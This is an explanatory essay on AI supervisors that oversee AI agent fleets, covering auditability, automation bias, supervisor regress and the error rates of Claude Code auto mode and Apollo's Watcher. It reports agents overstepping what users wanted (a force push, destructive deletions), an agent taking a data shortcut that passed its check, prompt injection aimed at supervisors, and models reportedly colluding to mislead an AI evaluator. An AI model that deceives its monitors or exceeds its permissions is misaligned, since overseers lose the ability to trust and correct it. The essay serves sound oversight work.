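# AI supervisors for AI agents, and when they are a real check

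## AI agents, AI supervisors and what counts as evidence

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending an email that a chatbot would only draft for someone to send. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that receive goals, often in ordinary language, and tools for reaching them, such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that agents act independently for long stretches with little human attention, which makes them hard to supervise.

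Organisations now run many agents at once, and the agents produce more activity than the people responsible for them can read. One response is to have other AI systems read it. A worker agent is a system that carries out a task, and an agent fleet is a large number of worker agents that one organisation runs at the same time. A supervisory agent, or supervisor, is any AI system whose job is to judge what worker agents do. A monitor is a supervisor that reads activity and raises alerts but doesn't block anything itself. An AI auditor is a supervisor that examines the records after the work is over.

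### A coding agent at work

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to move a company's billing program to a newer version of its database. In a few lines of reasoning, the agent decides to look first for the place where the program opens its database connection, since there is probably only one. It then issues a command to search the source code. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and returns the output. This software, which *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the harness, also determines what the agent may touch. The agent reads the output, edits two files, runs the program's tests, reads the failures and edits again. Some hours later, as its 412th action, it deletes a folder of old test data. At the end it reports that the move is complete.

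Every command, edit or message in that story is an action. Programmers also use the term "tool call", because the agent acts by calling a tool outside the model. The reasoning at the start is a chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. The transcript is the record of the whole run, including messages, tool calls and their results.

Transcripts grow long even when the task is small. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which Magentic-One, a group of five cooperating agents, had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and retracing their steps meant reading a log of 7,230 words. Nobody will read transcripts that long for a whole fleet of agents. This is the reason for triage, in which a supervisor sorts the actions and sends only a small share to a human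 reviewer.

### Before, during and after

A supervisor can step in before an action runs. The harness holds the worker agent's proposed command until the supervisor allows or refuses it. Only this kind of check can prevent the harm that a particular action would do, but the supervisor has to decide before seeing the result. For example, deleting old test data looks harmless unless the supervisor knows that the folder holds the only copy.

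Shi and DiFranzo point out that approval comes too late if the payment has already been made or the message sent, and they show how easily this happens with code. Programmers commonly review an agent's changes just before merging them into the main version of a program. That works if the merge is the dangerous step, but not if the agent's tests have already contacted an outside service or one of its commands has exposed a password.

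A supervisor can also read the transcript as the agent works. It can then see the results of earlier actions and notice a pattern that no single command would reveal, though some of the damage may already be done by then. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic shutdown needs someone to have specified the trigger in advance, and that undoing an agent's work needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

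A supervisor that reviews the records after a run can take its time and consider the run as a whole. Passi and Singh give an example from a biology laboratory of what this can catch. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. They expected it to average the speeds of each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the final numbers fell within the permitted error and the task counted as a success. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

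People can restrict an agent before a run starts by limiting the folders it may open or the money it may spend. These settings are worth having, but as Zhao and colleagues observe in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a configuration can show what an agent could do, while showing what it did takes a record of the run.

### Monitoring, oversight and audit

Monitoring only requires that something watches the agent, while oversight requires that someone can find out what happened, intervene, and answer for the result. Passi and Singh divide oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. In their view, the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention (pause buttons and approval prompts) and neglected the knowledge and observation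 a user needs to decide when to intervene. An organisation also lacks oversight if its monitor sends accurate alerts to an inbox nobody opens, because it then has observation without intervention.

An audit also requires that someone else can check the findings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent's auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during the run and after it. So if an AI auditor reads old records and returns a score that nobody can trace back to them, it has done late monitoring rather than an audit.

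Public documents about AI agents describe monitoring much more often than other parts of supervision. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 such documents, 46 of them research papers, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces of activity. Only 6 made clear where a check occurs in relation to the consequential step, 4 showed that the checker was independent of the agent, 2 described how to recover from a bad action, and 1 described a way for affected people to challenge it. One person did most of the coding, the sample favoured technically detailed documents, and companies may have controls they do not publish. The counts therefore reflect what an outsider can find out, which is still what matters to anyone deciding whether to believe a claim about supervision.

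### Assertions and evidence

Suppose a supervisor reviews the billing project and reports, "Action 412 was safe." A reader can only decide whether to believe this assertion.

Now suppose the report gives the same verdict and adds the exact delete command, the storage system's own log of which files disappeared, and the rule the supervisor applied, which lets the agent delete files only inside its assigned folder. The reader can compare the file locations with the rule and may find that the supervisor was wrong. Evidence, in this sense, is a record that someone other than the supervisor can use to confirm or refute its verdict. The verdict is also narrower now, because the record can settle whether action 412 followed the rule, but whether the rule is enough to make a deletion safe requires a separate argument.

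Zhao and colleagues use this contrast to define when a claim about an agent is auditable. Four things must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that will settle the claim and who writes each of them, and the rule for deciding. The records must also be obtainable. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

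The paper's worked example, which uses records invented for teaching, concerns a firm that says a person approves every external email from its document agent. The checkable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, and that a signed-in person approved that permission beforehand. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the permissions stored on an authorisation server, and the mail gateway's log of what it delivers.

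For one email, all three records agree. A second email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server holds no permission that covers it. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the firm's claim about the whole month. A third email also lacks a permission in the surviving records, but the server's log for that hour has been lost. The authors call this case "undecidable" because the permission may well have existed.

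The agent's log contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log contains four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra one, or a person using the account may have. Someone reading only the agent's log would not know the fourth email existed. Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that this problem affects every supervisor that works from transcripts alone. The proof compares two versions of March. In one, the agent sent only approved emails. In the other, it also sent one without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both, so a method that reads only the log cannot tell which version happened and cannot soundly declare the claim supported.

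The missing element is an independent record, one that a system makes and keeps where neither the worker agent nor the supervisor can change it. The proof assumes that such records are accurate, but in practice someone has to establish this. The proof also shows that a single well-documented violation can refute a claim that an agent always follows a rule, while supporting the claim requires some assurance that no violation has gone unrecorded.

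Collecting more records does not always help. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) separates the integrity of a record from whether it can be used to answer a question, and argues that logs well protected against tampering often cannot settle findings that depend on how events relate to one another. An authentic entry for action 412 proves that a folder disappeared, but not whether another team's program needed it.

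### Why an explanation is not enough

Supervisors built on language models rarely give a verdict without a paragraph of reasons, which is usually fluent and specific. These reasons are not independent evidence for the verdict, because the same model produced both. If it misread the delete command, the reasons may repeat the misreading in more detail.

An experiment in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) supports this worry. AI judges compared pairs of summaries, one from an older text-extraction program and one from a language model, drawn from a set of 1,000. The texts stayed the same, and only the labels beside them changed: no label, the true source, the two sources swapped, or an official-looking badge that carried no information. The labels influenced both the verdicts and the explanations, though a judge working from the texts should have ignored them. The judges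 therefore gave reasons for preferences that the texts had not produced. The experiment used summaries, so how strongly the effect carries over to judging an agent's actions is still unknown, but I would be surprised if it vanished.

The remedy they tested was to have the judge write notes on each summary, with cited passages, and then score from those notes alone, without editing them. This made the judge markedly less sensitive to the labels.

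The worker agent's chain of thought needs similar caution because it may not reflect what drove the agent's behaviour, and a supervisor may misjudge it even when it does. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines the second problem on its own, using a jury of three OpenAI models that assessed another model's analysis of security flaws in code. The paper documents a mistake by the jury that missing information cannot explain, since each juror had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer.

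An explanation is still useful if it points to the command, the result and the rule, because a reader can then check the records, and the quality of the prose doesn't matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether monitors can locate the evidence for a finding as well as make the finding.

### Error rates and the five questions

Even a supervisor that cites its evidence can miss misbehaviour, and four terms help describe how. Coverage is the share of agent activity that a supervisor examines. Recall is the share of real misbehaviour that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all activity that is misbehaviour.

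None of these means much alone. A supervisor that flags everything has perfect recall, so Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that auditors should report detection and false alarms together or not at all. A high base rate can also make a useless tool score well. In a test that Zhao and colleagues report, a rule that labelled every agent configuration as having excessive permissions scored from 0.154 to 0.763, where 1 is perfect, because the share of configurations with that fault differed between collections.

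An organisation that relies on an AI supervisor without ever checking its verdicts has added a system that nobody audits. Five questions help to tell whether an organisation has done this.

1. What does the supervisor see? It may receive every command and result, or the chain of thought as well, or only a summary that the worker agent wrote. In the last case it can inherit whatever the summary leaves out.

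2. How often is it right? An answer needs both recall and the false-positive rate, measured on cases that resemble the work in question.

3. What evidence does it leave? Someone who doubts a verdict should be able to find the action, its result and the rule, and to learn which system recorded them.

4. How independent is it? Ghanem and Al-Bander grade this from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components it shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade counts. An auditor whom a regulator appoints, but who uses the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own account, therefore gets 0. The scheme is a proposal with a mathematical model behind it, and its authors have not measured it on deployed agents.

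5. Who acts on its findings? Somebody needs the authority to stop the agent or repair the damage, and enough time and knowledge to use it. Without these, Passi and Singh warn, the person nominally in charge mostly serves to absorb the blame.

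## The proposal to have AI agents guard other AI agents, and the main objection

Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, calls AI supervisors "guardian agents". Gartner (2025) divides their work into three kinds. Reviewers check the output of AI systems for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do so that a person or another AI system can look into it. Protectors change or block an agent's actions or permissions while it runs. When the coding agent moves a billing program to a new database, a protector would hold the command that deletes the old test data, a monitor would report it, and a reviewer would check the agent's final claim that the move is complete.

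Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* predicts that these abilities will arrive in stages, with quality control first, then observation, and finally protection, when guardians detect a rogue system and shut it down before it does harm. The company's February 2026 market guide set a stricter standard. According to an unsigned summary, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a product counts as a guardian agent only if it tracks which agents exist and what they do, continuously assesses their security and compliance, and can intervene while they run.

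Gartner also wants companies to own their guardians. A cloud provider can supervise the agents on its own platform, but its safeguards don't cover an agent's calls to tools that belong to someone else. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the guide's call for "independent guardian agent layers" that work across all the platforms a company uses. "Independent" here means independent of the cloud provider, so a company could own its guardian and still run it on the same language model as the agents it watches.

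### The case from volume, and who makes it

Gartner's main argument is that agents are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. Its analyst Avivah Litan said in 2025 that when many agents exchange messages at high speed, "humans cannot keep up with the potential for errors and malicious activities". In an announcement carried by Business News This Week, *Gartner Identifies Six Steps to Manage AI Agent Sprawl*, the company predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025.

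That is a forecast, and adoption started low. When Gartner polled 147 technology leaders in May 2025, 24% had deployed a few agents (fewer than a dozen) and another 4% had deployed more. Guardian agents are newer still, and the February 2026 guide, as quoted by The Hacker News, describes their deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots".

Most of the people who make this case also sell related products or services. Gartner sells research on guardian agents and covers the control of AI agents at its conferences. Orchid Security, which wrote the article in The Hacker News, sells tools for managing agents' identities and permissions, and Gartner's guide lists it as a vendor. Holistic AI, another listed vendor, advertises its inclusion and links to a copy of the guide on Gartner's website, although this type of guide doesn't rate the companies it names. The start-up investor Y Combinator has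 funded 106 companies that make tools for observing AI systems, according to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, an Argentine news report.

Forecasts of company spending on guardians deserve some caution. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that guardians would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. Eight months later, the summary of the guide gives a lower prediction for the same year, at least 6%, or more than $3 billion. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports Gartner's estimate that businesses currently spend less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardians.

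A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. But neither Gartner's announcements nor these vendors' articles give a recall or false-positive rate for any guardian agent. A buyer can learn from them why supervision is hard, but very little about whether the products do it well.

### How many reviewers a fleet would need

Simple arithmetic can support the argument from volume without any forecast. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that one of its internal platforms had about 30,000 agents running at once. Suppose, with figures invented for this example, that each agent takes one consequential action per minute and that a person needs 30 seconds to review it. Each minute would then create 15,000 minutes of reviewing, so 15,000 people would have to be working at any given moment. If an AI supervisor passed on only 1% of the actions, 150 people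 would be enough.

| Arrangement | Actions for people to review, per minute | Time per review | Reviewers needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every consequential action | 30,000 | 30 seconds | 15,000 |
| A supervisor passes on 1% | 300 | 30 seconds | 150 |
| A supervisor passes on 1%, and reviewers look more carefully | 300 | 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| No supervisor, but tighter permissions cut consequential actions to one per agent every 100 minutes | 300 | 30 seconds | 150 |

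Thirty seconds per review is an optimistic estimate. To judge whether an agent may delete a folder, a reviewer may have to find out whether another copy exists, and at five minutes per review, reviewing even the 1% takes 1,500 people. These figures are for reviewers working at the same time, so a fleet that runs day and night needs several shifts.

As the last row shows, limiting what agents can do saves as much human attention in this example as a supervisor that filters out 99% of actions. So the arithmetic shows that people can't review everything a large fleet of unrestricted agents does, but not that an AI supervisor is the only solution. A company can also run fewer agents or give most of them less power. Gartner (2026) itself recommends light controls for agents that can only read data, and reserves continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown for agents that act on their own.

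Emre Kazim, a co-founder of Holistic AI, goes further in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). He argues that human review never stops a failure that happens at machine speed and at best explains it afterwards, so people should set the rules and let AI systems enforce them. This is plausible for a trading program that loses money within milliseconds, but less convincing for a coding agent that tries to delete a folder, because the harness can hold the command until someone has looked at it. The delay costs money, and the business can decide whether to accept that.

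### What happens to people who review agents

A person who sees a harmful action may not recognise it, although the table is based on the assumption that they will. Research on human reviewers has found that people who work with automated systems tend to accept what the system suggests even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this bias along with some related weaknesses. People are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming an opinion, and they stop paying close attention when they have to approve one request after another. For example, an engineer who has just approved 411 harmless commands will find it harder to notice that the 412th deletes the only copy of something.

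Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so the problem gets worse with time. They build on Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared when the system fails. A programmer who only approves an agent's code gradually loses touch with it and may then be unable to find a simple fault. They also describe a possible feedback loop through training, since developers commonly train models on human feedback and a tired reviewer gives poor feedback.

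Their remedies include deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of reviewers, training in how to recognise fatigue, and work that maintains reviewers' own skills. The paper combines a review of other people's research with an argument. Much of that research concerns chatbots, essay writing or older kinds of automation, and the authors did not follow a group of people supervising agents to see whether they got worse at it. The link between Bainbridge's operators and people who approve an agent's commands is reasonable but has had little testing.

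Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who supervise agents as part of their job, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers restricted agents beforehand, worked out plans with them, watched them at work and reviewed the results. But they also looked for ways to save effort, and some of their shortcuts are risky. They treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, although earlier studies cited in the paper had found agent-written code that passed its tests and still didn't work. Mitchell and colleagues, describing the same interviews, report that developers also took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

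Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were fairly experienced with agents. The interviews show which shortcuts exist but can't show how common they are or how many mistakes go unnoticed because of them.

Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a biology laboratory offers a more encouraging case. An agent had to label each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong in the data. This check takes one glance, and it works because Ryo knows how flies walk without relying on the agent.

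A reviewer can miss other errors in the same glance. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, another language, starts at one. An agent that passes data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one frame of video, yet the code still runs and the lines still alternate. Ryo's team could look for such errors at its own pace, with expert knowledge and tasks it had designed itself, while a reviewer with 30 seconds per action has none of these advantages.

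Samir Passi co-authored all three of these works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be. None of them measures what share of harmful actions human reviewers miss. Still, Gartner, writing from a commercial standpoint, similarly warns that approvals can deteriorate under time pressure and create "a false sense of safety".

A supervisor that filters actions reduces the reviewers' workload but doesn't remove their automation bias. It may even make the bias worse, because each case now arrives with the supervisor's opinion attached. Suppose that one action in 100,000 is harmful and that the supervisor passes on 1% of actions, including all the harmful ones. The 30,000 agents take 43.2 million actions a day, so the reviewers receive 432,000 cases, of which 432, or one in a thousand, are harmful. A reviewer who checks two cases a minute sees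 960 in an eight-hour shift, and on average about one of them is harmful.

### The unaudited layer

These findings support the case for AI supervisors, since they suggest that even a company that could afford 15,000 human reviewers would be disappointed with the results. They also lead to the main objection, because automation bias applies to a supervisor's verdicts as much as to a worker agent's output.

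1. People rely on the supervisor's verdicts. They look at the actions it flags and leave the rest alone.
2. Nobody can check those verdicts against evidence.
3. The supervisor is itself an AI system, and nobody knows its errors any better than they know the errors of the worker agents.
4. The organisation has therefore moved its reliance from one poorly understood system to another, and it may feel safer without being safer.

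People clearly rely on the supervisor's verdicts, since that is the purpose of triage. In the example above, 99% of actions go ahead with only the supervisor's approval.

People can understand some kinds of supervisor better than the agents they supervise. For example, an engineer can read a fixed rule that blocks deletions outside an agent's assigned folder and predict exactly what it will do. According to the summary of Gartner's guide, guardians should normally use such rules first, then statistical checks for unusual behaviour, and a language model's judgment last, because it costs the most. This order also puts the parts that people understand best first. The objection that nobody knows the supervisor any better than the agents mainly concerns cases that rules can't settle, such as whether a deletion fits what the user wanted. For those cases, the guide recommends going straight to a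 model.

Whether anyone can check the verdicts depends on which records the company keeps and who can obtain them, so the objection has to be tested separately for each deployment.

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers Who Will Own the Failure*, a post by a member of the public on a European Commission discussion site, adds financial incentives to the argument. It describes a company that deploys agents too fast for human review, buys an automated supervisor built on similar models, and shows the supervisor's clean reports to regulators as proof of care. Nobody finds out whether the reports are true. The author compares this arrangement with credit ratings before 2008, when the companies being assessed paid for their own ratings.

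The comparison holds for incentives, since a vendor that raises too many alarms may lose its customer. But the post gives no measurements, and it overreaches in places. It treats one law firm's filing of invented court citations as conclusive proof that human review cannot work. It also predicts that worker agents will steadily learn to get around their supervisors, which would require someone to train or adjust the agents in response to the supervisors' alerts. Some companies may do this, but having a supervisor doesn't require it.

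### Guards for the guardians

Gartner accepts part of the objection. Without independent safeguards, its analysts write in a passage that IT Brew quotes, supervisors "could inadvertently introduce new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges". The company calls the safeguards "metagovernance". An unsigned set of notes, *Guardian Agent Metagovernance (Guards for the Guardians)*, lists the five controls that the guide recommends:

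- The guardian has its own identity and only the access it needs. If it logged in as the user whose agent it supervises, the records could not distinguish its actions from that person's.
- Filters examine what goes into the guardian and what comes out, because a supervisor reads text that outsiders may have written, and that text may contain instructions meant to mislead it.
- The guardian works inside limits, with a fixed list of permitted operations, a cap on how many it can perform, trial runs, and a way to undo them.
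- Someone watches how it behaves, for example whether it suddenly begins to intervene much more often.
- A log that nobody can alter records each of its decisions with the time.

Most of these controls limit the damage a faulty guardian can do, which matters because it has the power to stop other systems, but they don't show whether its verdicts are right. A guardian could have exactly the access it needs, stay within its limits, intervene at a steady rate and still approve every harmful deletion. Only the log can help someone judge the verdicts, and only if it contains more than the verdicts themselves. The notes on metagovernance suggest recording the action, the rule that applied and the information the guardian had at the time, which would at least let someone review whether a block was justified.

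Another AI system could also check the guardian, and some vendors already offer this. DTEX's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) advertises a product in which one agent investigates security alerts and a second reviews its conclusions, which the company calls "a guardian for the guardian". The second agent sends back any case it finds unconvincing.

This raises the question of who checks the reviewing agent. If the answer is always another AI system, the question repeats without end, which philosophers call a regress. Extra layers can still reduce errors. Suppose a supervisor misses one harmful action in ten, and a second supervisor examines everything the first let through and also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful action in a hundred gets past both. But if they use the same model and misread the same commands, one in ten still gets through.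 The company would see the same reassuring reports in both cases. To tell which case it is in, it needs evidence of which actions were harmful from a source other than more AI supervisors' verdicts.

### Simon Willison's objections

Simon Willison, a programmer and technology blogger, also warns that an agent doing something malicious might suspect that another AI is watching and try to deceive it, Cadena 3 reports. He points to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which he says models worked together to mislead an AI evaluator.

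If he is right, a supervisor's error rate depends on the kind of failure, and a company can't measure it just once. A supervisor might catch nine out of ten careless deletions, where the agent makes no effort to hide anything, and far fewer deliberate ones. The company would have to know which kind it had measured. Careless failures still matter, however. Gartner, quoted by DTEX, predicts that through 2028 at least 80% of unauthorised actions by agents will come from breaches of company policy or "misguided AI behavior", and the rest from malicious attacks. But "misguided AI behavior" is a broad category that could include an agent that deceives its supervisor.

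Willison would prefer to keep detailed logs of exactly what an agent does and search them with ordinary, non-AI software. Inc. Russia gives a similar account and emphasizes records of network traffic. Willison thinks much of what went wrong at the AI companies was a failure of basic security, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had watched its agents' network activity closely enough. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, told the same reporters that hardly any of this is new to security specialists.

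Ordinary software has advantages here. A program that lists every outside address an agent contacted doesn't have to interpret the agent's intentions, and clever wording in a transcript won't change the list. It can also cover every action, however many agents are running. It is much weaker on questions of meaning, such as whether the user would have wanted the agent to send a particular file.

The volume of data is also a problem. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research and one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said there was too much data to understand what had happened without relying on AI. His remark is consistent with Willison's. Investigators can use even an unreliable AI to search a large record and then look up the entries it points to, as long as the record itself is reliable and neither the agents nor the AI doing the search wrote it.

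### Where the regress can stop

This suggests that the chain of supervisors can end at an independent record. *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, an essay on a blog about unverified agents, points out that sending the agent's own log to secure storage doesn't make it independent, because the storage protects false entries as well as true ones. The author wants a separate recorder in the path between the agent and the outside world, like an aircraft's flight recorder, which the pilots don't write to.

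The same reasoning applies to a guardian that keeps the only record of its own decisions. If a storage system independently logs every deletion, someone can check the guardian's claim that no folder disappeared against that log, without a third AI system. The company still has to establish that the log is complete, but logging deletions is a simple, repetitive job that engineers can test in advance, unlike a language model's job of judging whether deletions are wise. The regress stops in practice because later checks are easier to verify than earlier ones, and some of them involve no judgment.

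A person can also end the chain. The notes on metagovernance propose a last guardian that has a very narrow task and is audited by people on a fixed schedule. They also suggest that people review a sample of the actions a guardian has blocked, to see how often it blocks harmless ones. To find the harmful actions it misses, people have to sample the actions it allowed, which is much more work because there are so many of them.

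In the running example, the supervisor lets through 29,700 actions a minute. Suppose people examine a random one in 10,000 of these and spend five minutes on each. That is about three actions a minute, or nearly 4,300 a day, which 15 reviewers can manage. If they find nothing wrong in a day's sample, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful actions is below three divided by the sample size, or about 0.07%. Since the supervisor lets through 42.8 million actions a day, that limit is equivalent to about 30,000 harmful actions a day. A month of clean samples would lower it to about 1,000 a day.

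Even this assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see, which research on automation bias gives little reason to expect. Random spot checks can therefore expose a supervisor that fails often, with modest effort, but they are a poor way to rule out rare disasters. For those, it makes more sense to compare every action with an independent record, where a simple rule can make the comparison, and to reserve human attention for the few actions that can't be undone.

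### A useful filter and a check that others may rely on

A guardian can do some good even if nobody can check it. If it blocks a command that would have deleted the only copy of a company's billing data, the data survives whether or not anyone learns why the guardian blocked the command. The objection about unaudited layers doesn't apply to this benefit. A company may reasonably install an unproven filter if it costs little, seldom gets in the way and leaves every other precaution in place. The company still has to weigh the filter's own risks, because a guardian that wrongly stops a thousand agents can cause an outage.

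A month without alarms doesn't show a customer, an insurer or a regulator that the guardian makes the agents safe. The agents may have behaved well, or the guardian may have missed the harm they did. These outsiders also can't see any disasters the guardian prevented. They need to know how much harm it misses, and they need records that would have shown them if it missed a lot.

In his article for SiliconANGLE, Kazim anticipates the objection that AI overseeing AI resembles a police force that investigates itself. He replies that the arrangement works if the supervising system is separate from the one it supervises, people define the rules, and every action is logged, open to inspection and reversible. These conditions are sensible except for reversibility, since nobody can reverse a payment that has left the country or a message that someone has read. But a buyer can't tell from the vendor's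 description whether a particular product meets them.

The distinction between a useful filter and a reliable check also matters inside a company, because people tend to drop old precautions once a new one is in place. IT Brew reports Gartner's prediction that by 2029 guardian agents will let more than 70% of companies do without about half of the existing security systems that protect their agents' activities. A guardian that works alongside those systems is useful if it catches a few things they miss, but once it replaces them, everything it misses gets through. A company that wants to let an agent work outside its own folder because a guardian now watches deletions first needs to know how many bad deletions the guardian fails to stop.

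## Supervisors that approve or block a coding agent's next action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran most commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests. Other users had turned the requests off and let the agent act without approval. Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides on actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Auto mode is now the default for most people who use Claude Code in a terminal.

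Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, offers a separate supervisor called Watcher, which works with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When it launched in February 2026, Watcher could only flag problems, and Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) lists blocking as a planned feature. Watcher now also blocks actions.

### From the command to the verdict

The billing agent's 412th action is a command to delete a folder of old test data. Claude Code first checks the command against any fixed rules the engineer or company has written, which can allow it, refuse it or require Claude Code to ask the engineer. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without further review, because the engineer can usually undo an edit with version control. Delete commands aren't exempt from review, so this one goes to the classifier.

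The classifier receives the engineer's messages, the agent's earlier commands (apart from simple look-ups), the delete command and the project's file of standing instructions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code also checks which files have changes that aren't stored in version control and gives the classifier the result.

Claude Code withholds the agent's prose and the output of its commands from the classifier. The classifier's input therefore omits the agent's claim that the folder was obsolete and the list of the folder's contents. Anthropic removes the prose because it could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removes the output because files and web pages can contain instructions that an outsider planted to hijack an AI system, an attack known as prompt injection. As a result, the classifier sometimes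 lacks a fact it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

The classifier first does a quick check, in which it outputs a single word and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. If it flags the command, a slower check reviews the same material but reasons in writing before deciding. The slower check might refuse the deletion because the engineer asked for a new database and said nothing about deleting anything, and because the default rules forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

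When the classifier blocks a command, the agent is told and looks for a safer route, which here might mean leaving the folder alone. The engineer can also clear the block by telling the agent to delete that particular folder, though "clean up" would be too vague. Anthropic doesn't let user messages override a few rules, including the default one against sending confidential data outside. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

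### How often auto mode is right

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Arrangement | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
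|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At these rates, the quick check would stop 850 of 10,000 harmless actions, and the slower check would release all but 40 of those. Out of 1,000 overeager actions, the quick check would miss 66. The slower check couldn't catch these, because it examines only what the quick check flagged, and it would wrongly release another 104.

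The 17% figure is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so by a standard calculation the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so they exclude oversteps that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a program), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which overwrites the project's stored history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

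Ambiguous requests may be even harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes were made through file edits that the classifier doesn't review.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) doesn't update the 17% or the 0.4%. The default classifier has since changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the March table describes an older system. The August article reports a different measurement, in which Apollo planted artificial attacks in real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

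It also reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covering 72 prompt injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result, and the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

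### Watcher's different choices

Watcher also starts with rules, about 60 of them. In Apollo's own work, such rules settled 55% of all actions. A small, cheap model scores the rest from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic) and passes about 6% of all actions to a larger model for the final decision. By default, Watcher stops an action if the larger model scores it 6 or higher. Depending on the settings, it then either rejects the action and gives the agent the reasoning, or shows the engineer the score with an explanation and lets the engineer decide.

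Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* includes the full scoring guide, which leaves much to judgment. Deleting files that are outside the task and not in version control scores 4, while destroying production data beyond recovery scores 9. The billing agent's delete command could receive either score, depending on what is in the folder. The output of an earlier command may well show what is there, but Apollo considers hiding such output from the supervisor a reasonable compromise, because it found that this makes checks much faster and cheaper and only slightly less accurate.

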